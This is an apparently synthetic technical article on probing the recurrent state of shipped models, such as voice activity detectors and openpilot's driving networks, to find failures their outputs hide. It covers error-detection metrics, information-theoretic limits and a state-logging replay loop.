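# Reading the internal state of a deployed recurrent model to find failures its outputs do not show

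## What a shipped recurrent model keeps in memory and what it shows

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it takes in the newest piece of data and its *recurrent state*, a set of numbers it computed at the previous step. Because the state holds traces of earlier input, a network that receives a few hundredths of a second of sound at a time can still distinguish the middle of a word from a slammed door. Engineers have put such networks into driver-assistance systems, speech software and robots, often because a small device has to run them all day and reprocessing its whole recording at every step would take too much computation.

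People who use these products almost never see the model's internal state. They feel the steering wheel move or see a microphone icon light up. If the model starts to go wrong, for example because someone mounted the camera at an odd angle, its internal state may change well before the steering does, or the steering may be wrong but look normal. Attempts to catch such failures by reading the state have had mixed results.

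A *shipped model* is a trained model that its developer has released for use and whose weights (the numbers set by training) the investigator does not change. An *activation* is any intermediate number the network computes between input and output, whether or not the network passes it to the next step. The *output head* is the last part of the network, which turns activations into the values the user sees. The *output interface* is everything the product exposes, including those values, any confidences attached to them, and the decisions left after other software applies thresholds and smoothing.

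### The recurrence

Two equations cover most of the models in question:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = f(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the recurrent state and $y_t$ is the output. The function $g$ updates the state and $f$ is the output head. Training fixes both functions, so in a shipped model only the state changes as the sequence goes on.

In a voice activity detector, the small program that decides whether a microphone is picking up speech, $x_t$ is a slice of audio, typically a few tens of milliseconds long. The state $h_t$ is one or two vectors of perhaps a hundred numbers each, and $y_t$ is a single number, the probability of speech. The product often exposes even less, such as an on/off signal that stays on briefly after the probability drops to avoid cutting off the ends of words. In a driving model, $x_t$ is one or more camera frames, $h_t$ is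 a summary of the last stretch of road, and $y_t$ is a planned path and estimates about lanes and other cars.

Many textbooks let the head read $h_t$ alone. Keeping $x_t$ in the second equation matters because some systems have a route from the current input to the output that bypasses memory. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) presents RAMBLE, a driving system whose controller picks each command from a compressed version of the present sensor data and from a separate vector that summarises recent history. In a system of that shape a damaged memory need not damage the command, since the controller may depend mostly on the present. (RAMBLE's memory network is a transformer over a window of recent observations, so it fits the second equation better than the first.)

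The update function can take many forms. In *an architecture for life*, George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, divided a learning agent into a representation function that compresses the sensor data, a dynamics function that summarises the past and predicts the future, and a prediction function (geohot, 2021). He accepted a recurrent network, a transformer, or even a Kalman filter for the dynamics function. A Kalman filter is a classical algorithm that tracks a hidden quantity by correcting a running estimate with each new measurement. Hotz also noted that the representation function may discard information the task does not need. Any information discarded this way is missing from $h_t$, so reading the state later cannot recover it.

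### Kinds of state

TensorFlow's *Working with RNNs* lists three built-in recurrent layers: a simple one, the long short-term memory (LSTM) that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) that Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014. What an investigator has to save depends on which layer the model uses.

An LSTM carries two vectors, a memory cell $c_t$ and a hidden activation, which by an unfortunate convention also has the symbol $h_t$:

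$$c_t = \phi_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates $\phi_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the new input and the previous hidden activation, and $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate for new content. When an entry of $o_t$ is close to zero, the matching entry of the cell has almost no effect on the output at that step, but it survives and may matter a hundred steps later. Recording only the hidden activation would miss it, so the state of an LSTM in the general recurrence is the pair made up of the hidden activation and the cell.

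A GRU merges the two roles into one vector:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

In a GRU, the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of each entry's old value the candidate $\tilde h_t$ replaces, and a reset gate sets how much of the old state enters that candidate. The layer passes the same vector to later layers that it keeps as memory, which makes a GRU simpler to inspect.

A state-space model's update is linear in the state, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, and its output is $C h_t + D x_t$. If the matrices are fixed, an input from $k$ steps ago contributes exactly $A^k B x_{t-k}$ to the current state, so one can calculate how fast its contribution fades. Newer versions such as Mamba let the matrices depend on the input, so the decay varies with the content. A deep state-space model has a separate state in every layer, and "the state" means all of these together.

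A cruder system keeps a rolling buffer of the feature vectors from the last $n$ frames, $h_t = (e_t, e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-n+1})$, and each update appends the newest vector and drops the oldest. This fits the first equation, but unlike a GRU, the buffer guarantees that a corrupted frame has no direct influence after $n$ steps.

Some networks recur over something other than time. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to one input before it produces an output, so its state at the tenth pass reflects the computation on that input, not a history of earlier inputs. Some driving models recur over waypoints, which is easy to misread in a diagram as recurrence over time. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) uses a model named TransFuser, whose GRU runs once for each future waypoint. Each step adds a displacement to the previous waypoint, starting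 from (0, 0), and passes its hidden state to the next step. The model in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Semantic Depth Cloud Mapping and Multi-agent* (2022) loads the features of the current scene into a GRU as its initial hidden state and loops until it has three waypoints. Both loops start over when the next camera frame arrives, so neither GRU carries memory from one frame to the next.

Developers can also remove a model's memory before release. The Autoware Foundation distributes METEOR, a driving network whose developers trained its temporal memory on an empty history and then removed that memory when they exported the model. The released file uses one frame at a time and has no state to read, regardless of what the training code contains.

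Much of the recent evidence on internal monitoring comes from transformers, which process a window of items by letting each one draw on the others through attention. A transformer produces activations at every step and in every layer, and an investigator can save and analyse them like a GRU state. Unlike a GRU state, however, they are not the next step's only record of the past, because that step can also use the items in the window. Many programs do store some of these activations, the "keys" and "values" that attention looks up, in a cache that passes from step to step. Strictly, the definition of recurrent state covers that cache, but the cache keeps each past position separate, and a program can delete it and rebuild it from the window. Rebuilding a GRU state requires replaying the sequence from its start. Results on transformers are therefore fairly direct evidence about whether activations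 contain signs of failure, and much less direct evidence about whether errors build up in a compressed memory.

### openpilot as an example

comma.ai's openpilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed on many ordinary cars while the driver keeps watching the road. Its code is public, and its architecture has changed in ways that match several of the kinds of memory above. Nobody seems to have published a study that reads its internal state to expose a failure, so it can illustrate where a state sits in a product and nothing more.

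In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined Supercombo, the main network in openpilot at the time, and built a copy of it. At each step Supercombo received two consecutive camera frames, a vector for the desired manoeuvre and a flag for left- or right-hand traffic. An image network reduced the frames to features, a GRU combined the features with its state, and a few fully connected layers produced a vector of 6,609 numbers. The vector held five candidate trajectories of 33 points, each with a confidence score, as well as lane lines, road edges and the position and speed of vehicles ahead. The system then kept the trajectory with the highest confidence. The copy's GRU has 512 units. The researchers trained the copy on trajectories alone, so it outputs only $5 \times (33 \times 3 + 1) = 500$ numbers.

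If the original GRU was about as wide as the copy, Supercombo's output was more than ten times longer than its state. The drastic narrowing came after the model produced that output. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), which tested a modified openpilot 0.8.13 with a real Toyota on a dynamometer, describes two key outputs for control, an estimate of where the car would be in half a second and a distance to the vehicle in front. A researcher who logs the full vector has far more information than a driver who feels the wheel, so a report that "the output looked normal" should specify which output.

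Comma.ai removed the GRU in version 0.9.0. The company explained in *openpilot 0.9.0* that GRUs tend to learn a compressed summary of the past, which had made the model lag and respond slowly to sudden changes. The replacement embeds each feature vector from a fixed-length history. This is an engineering judgement, and the post gives no measured comparison to support it, but a recurrent state could plausibly become outdated as the road changes.

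The same release also limited how much information the features can carry. During training, comma.ai adds random noise to the feature vector to stop the model from exploiting artefacts of the training simulator. The noise turns the vector into a Gaussian channel, which carries at most $\frac{n}{2}\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$ bits, where $n$ is the number of entries and $\text{SNR}$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The company tuned the ratio to allow about 700 bits per frame, while Supercombo's stacked input of 12 × 128 × 256 values would take around three million bits at eight bits a value. As a side effect, the features have room for only a small part of the scene, and if the visible cause of a fault is filtered out at this point, the features may contain no sign of the fault.

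Later versions split the model in two. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a vision network that extracts features from the images and a small transformer that reads the features of the last two seconds. The transformer outputs the next action as a desired curvature and acceleration. comma.ai then changed the attention over this history from a fixed-length form to a variable-length causal one, in which each moment can draw only on earlier ones, as it reported in *openpilot 0.10.3*. Its account in *openpilot 0.11* keeps the same division, with two seconds of context at five frames a second. (The cached keys and values in that account belong to the simulator that generates the training video, and have nothing to do with memory in the car.)

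*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Cinque, a shipped openpilot model, for a driving competition. It reports 352.9 million parameters in the vision encoder, 16.2 million in the temporal transformer with its planning head, and 12.5 million in the other output heads. These figures come from outside researchers, not comma.ai. The input is eight pairs of frames, 0.2 seconds apart, and the encoder turns each pair into 32 vectors of 512 numbers. The history therefore contains 131,072 numbers, compared with 512 in the GRU of the 2022 copy.

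Current openpilot has a short buffer with a transformer on top, so it is not recurrent in the sense of a GRU. It may also have had a loop through its own behaviour. The notes for version 0.9.7, reproduced in NewReleases' *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.7*, list past curvature as a new model input, and while openpilot is steering, past curvature depends on what the model did earlier. If that loop existed, an error could have returned through the input after the frame that caused it had left the buffer.

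The display shows lane lines and road edges that the vision network predicts. According to Goff and colleagues, these predictions serve for visualisation and never enter the steering policy. A driver therefore cannot check the policy's inputs by comparing the drawn lines with the road.

### A shifted input is not yet a failure

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. A *failure* is an error that matters for the task. Either can occur without the other, and much confusion about monitoring comes from treating evidence of a shift as evidence of a failure.

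comma.ai supplies a harmless shift. For one of the models behind version 0.10 it trained on frames that had gone through a lossy image compressor, although the cameras in customers' cars deliver frames without that loss. By the company's own assessment in *openpilot 0.10*, the lost detail was negligible and the driving policy did not get worse. A detector sensitive enough to pick up the compression would have raised an alarm about nothing.

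The reverse case is failure on familiar input. comma.ai acknowledged in *openpilot 0.11* that its earlier models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway, which is among the most familiar scenes for a driving model. The company traced the problem to its old simulator, which could reproduce only small changes in speed, so training contained few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to a reasonable speed. The stopped cars in *openpilot 0.10* are perhaps a cleaner example. The company's data included slow traffic, but the output that detects the vehicle ahead was trained on too little of it, because a filter excluded 78% of low-speed frames from that output's training. When comma.ai cut that share to 52%, detection of stationary vehicles improved markedly.

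A model's own errors can also cause the shift in its inputs. In the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, comma.ai describes how a policy trained only on human driving makes a small steering error. That error changes what the camera records next, which leads to another error, until the car is somewhere no human driver in the training data had been. A detector of unfamiliar input would respond late in this case, because the failure starts before the input becomes unfamiliar.

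The definition of failure also depends on the task. When Gao and colleagues ran the unmodified openpilot model in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders reconstructed real scenes, it had the best collision-avoidance score of the seven systems they compared (0.819). But it kept stalling, so it also had the lowest average route completion (0.217). A monitor with "collision" as its only failure label would have rated the model very highly despite the stalling.

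### Probes, novelty scores and AUROC

The usual tool for reading a state is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that an investigator fits to the activations of a frozen model in order to predict some chosen quantity. For failures the simplest version is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p_t$ is the estimated probability of failure. On a state of 512 numbers this means fitting 513 new ones, while the weights of the shipped model stay as they are. The investigator needs recorded examples with labels, failures among them. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the state. It does not show that the output head uses it.

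A *novelty score* doesn't need failure labels. It measures how much a state differs from the training states, for example by its distance from their average relative to their usual spread. A state can differ from the training states without the model failing, so a high score is only a reason to look more closely.

Researchers commonly grade both by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure. For example, three failures and four non-failures make twelve pairs, and a monitor that scores the failure higher in nine of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms on a system that seldom fails.

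The central question is when reading $h_t$ reveals a failure that $y_t$ does not. Writing the recurrence out gives $h_t = g(\dots g(g(h_0, x_1), x_2) \dots, x_t)$, so for a deterministic model everything in the state can be computed from the starting state, the weights and the full record of inputs. Any advantage of reading the state is therefore practical. The state might put the relevant information in a form that a small probe can use, or preserve the effect of inputs that nobody stored. The right baseline is a competent monitor that already uses inputs and outputs. The *incremental value* of internal activations is how much they improve such a monitor, and it can be zero.

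## Why the output can look normal when the state does not

A voice activity detector turns a few hundred numbers of state into a single probability, so many different states produce the same output. Some of those states are ordinary, and others may be far from any state the model reached in training. Whether the difference reaches the user depends on which parts of the state the output head uses, how strongly it compresses them, and how long the product waits before it acts. Toy models with one or two state variables are enough to work through these effects by hand.

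### Projection, saturation and delay

Suppose the state is $h = (h_1, h_2)$ and the head computes $y = \sigma(4h_1)$. The states (1, 0) and (1, 5) give exactly the same output, about 0.982, because the head uses only the *projection* of the state onto one direction and ignores the others. If $h_2$ normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then in the second state it is five standard deviations from its mean, and the output does not show it.

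Whether the odd value matters depends on how the update function $g$ uses it. If $g$ never feeds $h_2$ back into $h_1$, the value will never change this output, and an alarm would be false. But suppose $g$ subtracts $0.3h_2$ from $h_1$ at the next step. Then (1, 0) still gives 0.982, while (1, 5) moves to $h_1 = -0.5$ and an output of 0.119. The state contained a warning one step before the output changed. A network without memory can't provide this kind of warning, because it doesn't carry values that its output ignores into a later step.

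*Saturation* hides differences even in the direction that the head reads. With the same head, $h_1 = 2$ gives 0.99966 and $h_1 = 3$ gives 0.999994, and both print as 1.000. The slope of the output with respect to $h_1$ is $4y(1-y)$, which is 1 at $h_1 = 0$, about 0.07 at $h_1 = 1$ and about 0.00002 at $h_1 = 3$. A developer can undo this loss, but not the loss from projection, by exposing the sigmoid's inputs, which here are 8 and 12.

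*Delay* comes from slow memory combined with a threshold. Let a one-number state follow

$$h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} + 0.01\,u_t$$

from a start at zero, and let the product act when $h_t$ reaches 0.5. If the input $u$ steps from 0 to 1 and stays there, then $h_t = 1 - 0.99^t$, which crosses 0.5 at step 69. An alarm on the state at 0.1 fires at step 11. At 20 steps a second, that is 3.45 seconds against 0.55.

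Exposing the raw score would close part of this gap, or all of it if the score is $h_t$ itself, because any customer could then set an alarm on it at 0.1. But products often smooth the score again, for example with $s_t = 0.9s_{t-1} + 0.1h_t$, and act on $s_t$. The product then acts at step 79, while an alarm at 0.1 fires at step 11 on the state and at step 19 on the exposed score. The exposed score therefore gives 60 of the 68 steps of warning available from the state. An early alarm can also fire for an event the product would have ignored, perhaps rightly. This happens if $u$ drops back to 0 after 11 steps, because $h_t$ still peaks at about 0.105.

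The output of a trained recurrent network can leave out most of the variation in its state. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained small simulated networks on tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network had to trace a circle with two outputs, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a pulse at the start. The researchers tried to reconstruct the outputs from the state's largest principal components, which are the directions along which it varies most. In a network with small output weights, two components were enough ($R^2 = 0.99$, where 1 is a perfect fit). In a network with large output weights, two components reconstructed almost nothing ($R^2 = 0.005$). That network needed eight components for a good fit, even though five covered 90% of the state's variation.

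For a linear head with weights $w$ and state $x$, the output equals $\rho\,\|w\|\,\|x\|$, where $\rho$ measures how closely the state aligns with the weights. The task fixes the size of the output, and stable recurrent dynamics keep $\|x\|$ from becoming small, so $\rho$ must be small when the weights are large. Schuessler and colleagues call such networks oblique. The main part of their state can behave quite differently from the output. In the circle task, it rotated in the same direction in both conditions while the outputs rotated in opposite directions. Oblique networks also developed a feedback loop that suppresses noise along the output directions, which makes the output steadier than the state.

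These networks were solving their tasks, so the result concerns hidden activity rather than hidden failure. It is still a reason for caution when compressing a state to its largest components before analysing it, because in an oblique network this discards most of what drives the output.

### The same argument for image classifiers

The formal version of projection comes from work on image classifiers, which have no recurrent state. A classifier turns an image into a vector $\phi$ of $D$ features, and its head computes one score (a *logit*) per class, $z = W\phi + b$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual measure of confidence. Writing it as $s(\phi)$, a small change $\delta$ in the features gives

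$$s(\phi + \delta) \approx s(\phi) + \nabla s(\phi) \cdot \delta$$

If $\delta$ is orthogonal to the gradient $\nabla s$, the confidence does not change to first order. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the gradient spans a single direction. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, confidence is therefore locally insensitive to the other 767 directions.

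The number 767 is less alarming than it sounds, because any smooth score that consists of one number has the same property, even a perfect error detector. The gradient also points in a different direction for each image, and larger changes can affect the confidence through curvature. Shin and Kim therefore treat the result as a necessary condition. A signal that complements confidence has to vary in directions perpendicular to the gradient, but most signals that do so may have nothing to do with errors.

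How much information is lost also depends on which output the user gets. ViT-B/16 has 1,000 classes and only 768 features, so if its head has full rank, someone who receives all 1,000 logits could in principle recover the features exactly. The loss happens when the product reduces the logits to one probability. Internal access may likewise add little when a driving model exposes thousands of numbers, as some driving audits have found.

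### Signals that repeat the confidence

An extra signal adds information beyond confidence only if it still differs between right and wrong predictions among images with the same confidence, and many plausible signals do not. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested the idea that a prediction is fragile if slightly rotating, blurring or brightening the image changes it. They proved that the predicted label can flip only if the gap between the two largest logits is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the change in the logits. The gap is already in the ordinary output, so only the size of the change could add anything new. At a fixed gap, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

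Kalita and Singh also found exceptions. When an attacker had altered images to mislead the classifier, consistency under small input changes separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. Consistency also helped under some kinds of image noise, but that gain did not carry over to types of shift left out of the fitting. They changed the inputs and did not read internal features, but with either method, the extra signal has the best chance of adding information where something has corrupted the confidence itself.

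For features, the obvious signal is distance. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how far each image's features lay from the average for its predicted class. Distance alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.8224, compared with 0.9230 for confidence. Gogulapati then used logistic regression to combine distance with confidence and entropy (a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are). Adding distance lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814, which shows that an internal signal can make a monitor worse. The test used one training run and only clean images, so it is not evidence about shifted inputs.

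To find the reason, Shin and Kim varied three choices in such a distance score: which feature directions to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only with those of its predicted class. On ViT-B/16, the choice of comparison group mattered most, changing AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone. When they combined the score with confidence, the effect fell to about 0.2 points on every network they tried. They attribute this to training, which concentrates the differences between classes in the directions the head uses, so the distance to the predicted class mostly repeats what confidence already measures.

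By their account, the *residual* remained after the combination. This is the part of the feature vector left after removing the main directions of variation. The classification head can confidently label an image "violin" even when the image's residual is unlike those of the violins the network classified correctly in training.

### CANARY and the size of its gains

CANARY, the detector that Shin and Kim built on this idea, leaves the classifier's weights alone. It takes the features of correctly classified training images, finds their 512 largest principal components and removes them, which leaves a residual of 256 dimensions in ViT-B/16. For a new image it measures the distance from the residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, relative to correctly classified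 validation images, and combines them as

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The single weight $w$ comes from clean validation images, so the method needs no examples of the shift it will later meet.

The researchers tested five pretrained networks ("backbones") on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested each backbone under 77 shifted conditions, for a total of 385 combinations. The conditions were 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 combinations by the main measure. This measure averages the errors that remain as the system answers more or fewer of its most trusted cases, and corrects for the classifier's overall accuracy. By AUROC, CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence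 in 379 combinations, and the worst loss was 0.0002.

The average gains were small:

| Backbone | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, CANARY | Gain | Weight $w$ on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 | 0.70 |

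Out of a thousand pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, CANARY orders about nine more correctly than confidence does on EfficientNet-B4, and about one more on ViT-B/16. The largest gain for a whole family of shifts was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on the renditions.

Gains were generally larger where confidence was a poorer guide to errors. For example, of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, the one whose confidence was the better guide gained 0.08 percentage points and the other gained 0.42. Someone with a deployed classifier could therefore check how well its confidence ranks errors on ordinary data before deciding whether to use the features.

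There are reasons to read "382 of 385" cautiously. Seventy-five of the 77 conditions are corrupted copies of the same validation photographs, so the combinations are far from independent. The comparison included 19 other scores, but none was a monitor fitted to all 1,000 logits, so the experiment measures what features add to one number, not to the whole output. The explanation in terms of the residual is less secure than the result. On Swin-B, varying the number of principal components removed from 0 to 512 changed the combined score by less than 0.001, although the total gain was 0.0079. Shin and Kim reply that the combination cancels the redundant directions anyway. That may be right, but it means the removal step doesn't produce the gain.

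A recurrent model would add complications that did not arise here, because its features at one step depend on earlier steps. "Typical for the predicted class" would have to become something like "typical for this point in this kind of sequence".

### An older result on confidence far from the data

Researchers knew well before CANARY that a network's confidence can be high when it should be low. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero.

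The proof is short. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions and computes a plain linear function, plus a constant, inside each one. Take an input $x$ and scale it up to $\alpha x$. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so for large enough $\alpha$ the scaled input stays in one region for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, and the confidence in the leading class $k^*$ is

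$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every product $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem holds for almost every direction $x$, provided no two classes have the same linear coefficients in a region.

It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested random noise images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the images had to be scaled by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. After the researchers forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%.

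This is an extreme form of saturation. The logits keep growing and only the softmax hides this, so a user who saw either the logits or the scaled input would have good reason to be suspicious. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later gave a provable remedy, which is to add an output class that comes to dominate the others far from the data. The developer must build that class into the network, so the remedy is of little use to an investigator with a finished one.

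The theorem does not transfer directly to a GRU. Each entry of a GRU's state is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range stays in it. A head that reads only the state therefore has bounded logits and cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence. It can still be confidently wrong, since a logit bound of 12 allows a probability of 0.999994.

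### What the state can hold that the output cannot

Behind all of these examples is one inequality. Let $F$ be the event that the model fails, and let $I(F; X)$ be the mutual information between $F$ and some data $X$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $F$. The *data processing inequality*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restate, holds that no computation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. Applied to the output head and then to the state update of a deterministic model with a fixed starting state, it gives

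$$I(F; y_t) \;\le\; I(F; h_t, x_t) \;\le\; I(F; x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The left-hand inequality is the case for reading the state. Projection and saturation are ways in which it becomes strict. The right-hand inequality is the limit already noted, that a complete record of the inputs determines the state. (Faulty hardware is an exception. If a memory error alters $h_t$, the input record will not show it.)

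Both sides of the left-hand inequality refer to a single step. A log of outputs over ten minutes may well contain more information about a failure than the current state does, because the log keeps information that the state loses as it updates. A fair comparison therefore lets the external monitor use its whole log.

What remains is the chance that the state is easier to use than the raw record, and Xu and colleagues made that idea precise. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can actually use, such as all linear models, and define the remaining uncertainty $H_\mathcal{V}(F \mid X)$ as the lowest average log-loss that any member of the family achieves when it predicts $F$ from $X$. The usable information is the reduction in that loss:

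$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to F) = H_\mathcal{V}(F) - H_\mathcal{V}(F \mid X)$$

Computation can increase this quantity. Their example is an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

Suppose a recurrent device receives 1,000 random bits, one per step, and fails whenever the number of ones is odd. One entry of its state flips each time a one arrives. A linear monitor on the recorded bits has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever its weights, while a linear probe on the state has an AUROC of 1. The state adds no information to the recorded bits, because an observer who can count the ones can detect the failure without it. But an observer limited to linear models needs the state to do better than chance.

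Language models show the same pattern in practice. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the internal representations of BERT, a transformer trained on text, provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence, but are much more useful as input to other models.

The idea also gives incremental value an exact form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, the information in one variable that is usable beyond another. If $W$ stands for the logged inputs and outputs, the contribution of the state is

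$$H_\mathcal{V}(F \mid W) - H_\mathcal{V}(F \mid W, h_t)$$

The benefit of internal access is zero when the log $W$ is complete and the observer's model class $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. It grows when the log is incomplete or the observer's models are weak. Any reported benefit therefore depends on the monitor used for comparison, and it can disappear when that monitor is replaced with a better one.

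In theory the quantity is never negative, because a predictor can ignore the state, but Gogulapati's combined score still got worse. The theory assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the family, whereas Gogulapati fitted the regression to data with only 76 errors. The regression also minimised log-loss, which can improve without improving the ranking that AUROC measures.

### When the state looks normal too

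The right-hand inequality can also be strict, and then reading the state fails for the same reason that reading the output did. In the simplest case, the encoder discards the relevant difference between two inputs. For example, an encoder that reduces two pixels to their average turns both (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) into 0.5. If the model is right about one and wrong about the other, nothing computed from that average can distinguish them. This can happen even when both inputs are ordinary. comma.ai limited its features to roughly 700 bits per frame, which makes losses of this kind unavoidable, though training should favour keeping what the driving task needs.

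A second case involves unusual inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes networks that map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place in feature space, a fault known as *feature collapse*. The model it studies estimates uncertainty from how close an input's features are to those of the training data, so feature collapse makes it confident about unfamiliar inputs. The model's training objective directly encourages this collapse.

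More generally, training a network only to tell its classes apart does little to preserve other information about the input. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse, where different inputs are mapped to the same features, makes it impossible to detect shifted inputs from high-level features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that if an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same distance to every class centre and the same density computed from those distances. Probes and novelty detectors that read those features can't distinguish the two inputs either. Shin and Kim concede that CANARY cannot catch failures of this type, where a shifted image has features typical of the wrong class.

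Collapse is often partial, and an investigator can look for signs of it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links it to *neural collapse*, the tendency of a trained classifier to give all images of a class nearly identical features, and proposes a way to estimate uncertainty without retraining. If a model's features for a class have shrunk almost to a point, an unusual member of the class is hard to distinguish from the others by its features.

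Recurrent models can lose information in two further ways. First, their updates often squash large values. A GRU candidate is 0.995 when computed from a sum of 3 and 0.99999 when computed from a sum of 6, so a strong input and a far stronger one leave almost the same trace. Second, the effect of an input fades over time. In the delay example, a single odd input has only 1% of its original effect after 459 steps, or about 23 seconds. If the harm the input did is permanent, for example because the car is now in the wrong lane, the state may look ordinary while the failure continues. Features from an earlier layer, or states saved closer to the event, may still contain the trace. If they don't, the investigator has to go back to the recorded inputs.

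## Getting at the state without changing the weights

Going back to the recorded inputs helps only if somebody can run the same model on them again. The work therefore starts with the model file, and it goes in this order:

1. Obtain the file the product runs, and the code that calls it.
2. Find the tensors (arrays of numbers) that hold the state, including anything the calling code carries from one step to the next.
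3. Expose those tensors, so that a program outside the model can read them.
4. Check that the model still gives the same outputs.
5. Replay recorded inputs in the way the product would have processed them.
6. Log the state at every step with a time stamp.
7. Label the events in the recording, above all the failures, without looking at the state.

The weights stay the same throughout, though the third step can mean editing the file around them.

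### State as an input and an output

Many streaming models ship in ONNX, an open file format that stores a network as a graph of operations with named inputs and outputs. In the usual streaming design, the graph keeps no memory between calls. The calling program passes in the old state and gets back the new one, so the third step is already done.

The source code of Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice agents, shows how Silero, a small and popular voice activity detector, exposes its state. At 16,000 samples a second, each call takes 512 new samples (32 ms), the 64 samples before them, the sampling rate, and a state array of shape 2 × 1 × 128, and returns a speech probability and the next state array. A conversion for Apple devices, described in *CoreML Speech Models*, stores an LSTM's hidden activation and memory cell as two separate tensors of 128 numbers, so the 2 in the array shape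 of the ONNX version that Pipecat uses very likely stands for the same pair. An investigator who moves a probe from one version to the other has to check which half of the array is the hidden activation and which is the memory cell.

A saved state is incomplete without the 64 old samples, because the next output depends on them. They are easy to overlook because they are raw audio rather than something the network computed.

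A replay with logging needs little more than a loop:

```
model    = load("detector.onnx")       # weights as shipped
state    = zeros(2, 1, 128)
context  = zeros(1, 64)                # last 64 samples of audio
position = 0

for chunk in full_chunks(recording, 512):
    x = join(context, chunk)
    prob, state = model.run(x, state, 16000)
    context   = last(x, 64)
    position += 512
    log(position, clock_time(position), prob, copy(state))
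    if product_resets_at(position):
        state, context = zeros(2, 1, 128), zeros(1, 64)
```

The log timestamps each state with the end time of its chunk. Using the start time would make every reading appear 32 ms earlier than it could have been available, which would overstate how early any warning came.

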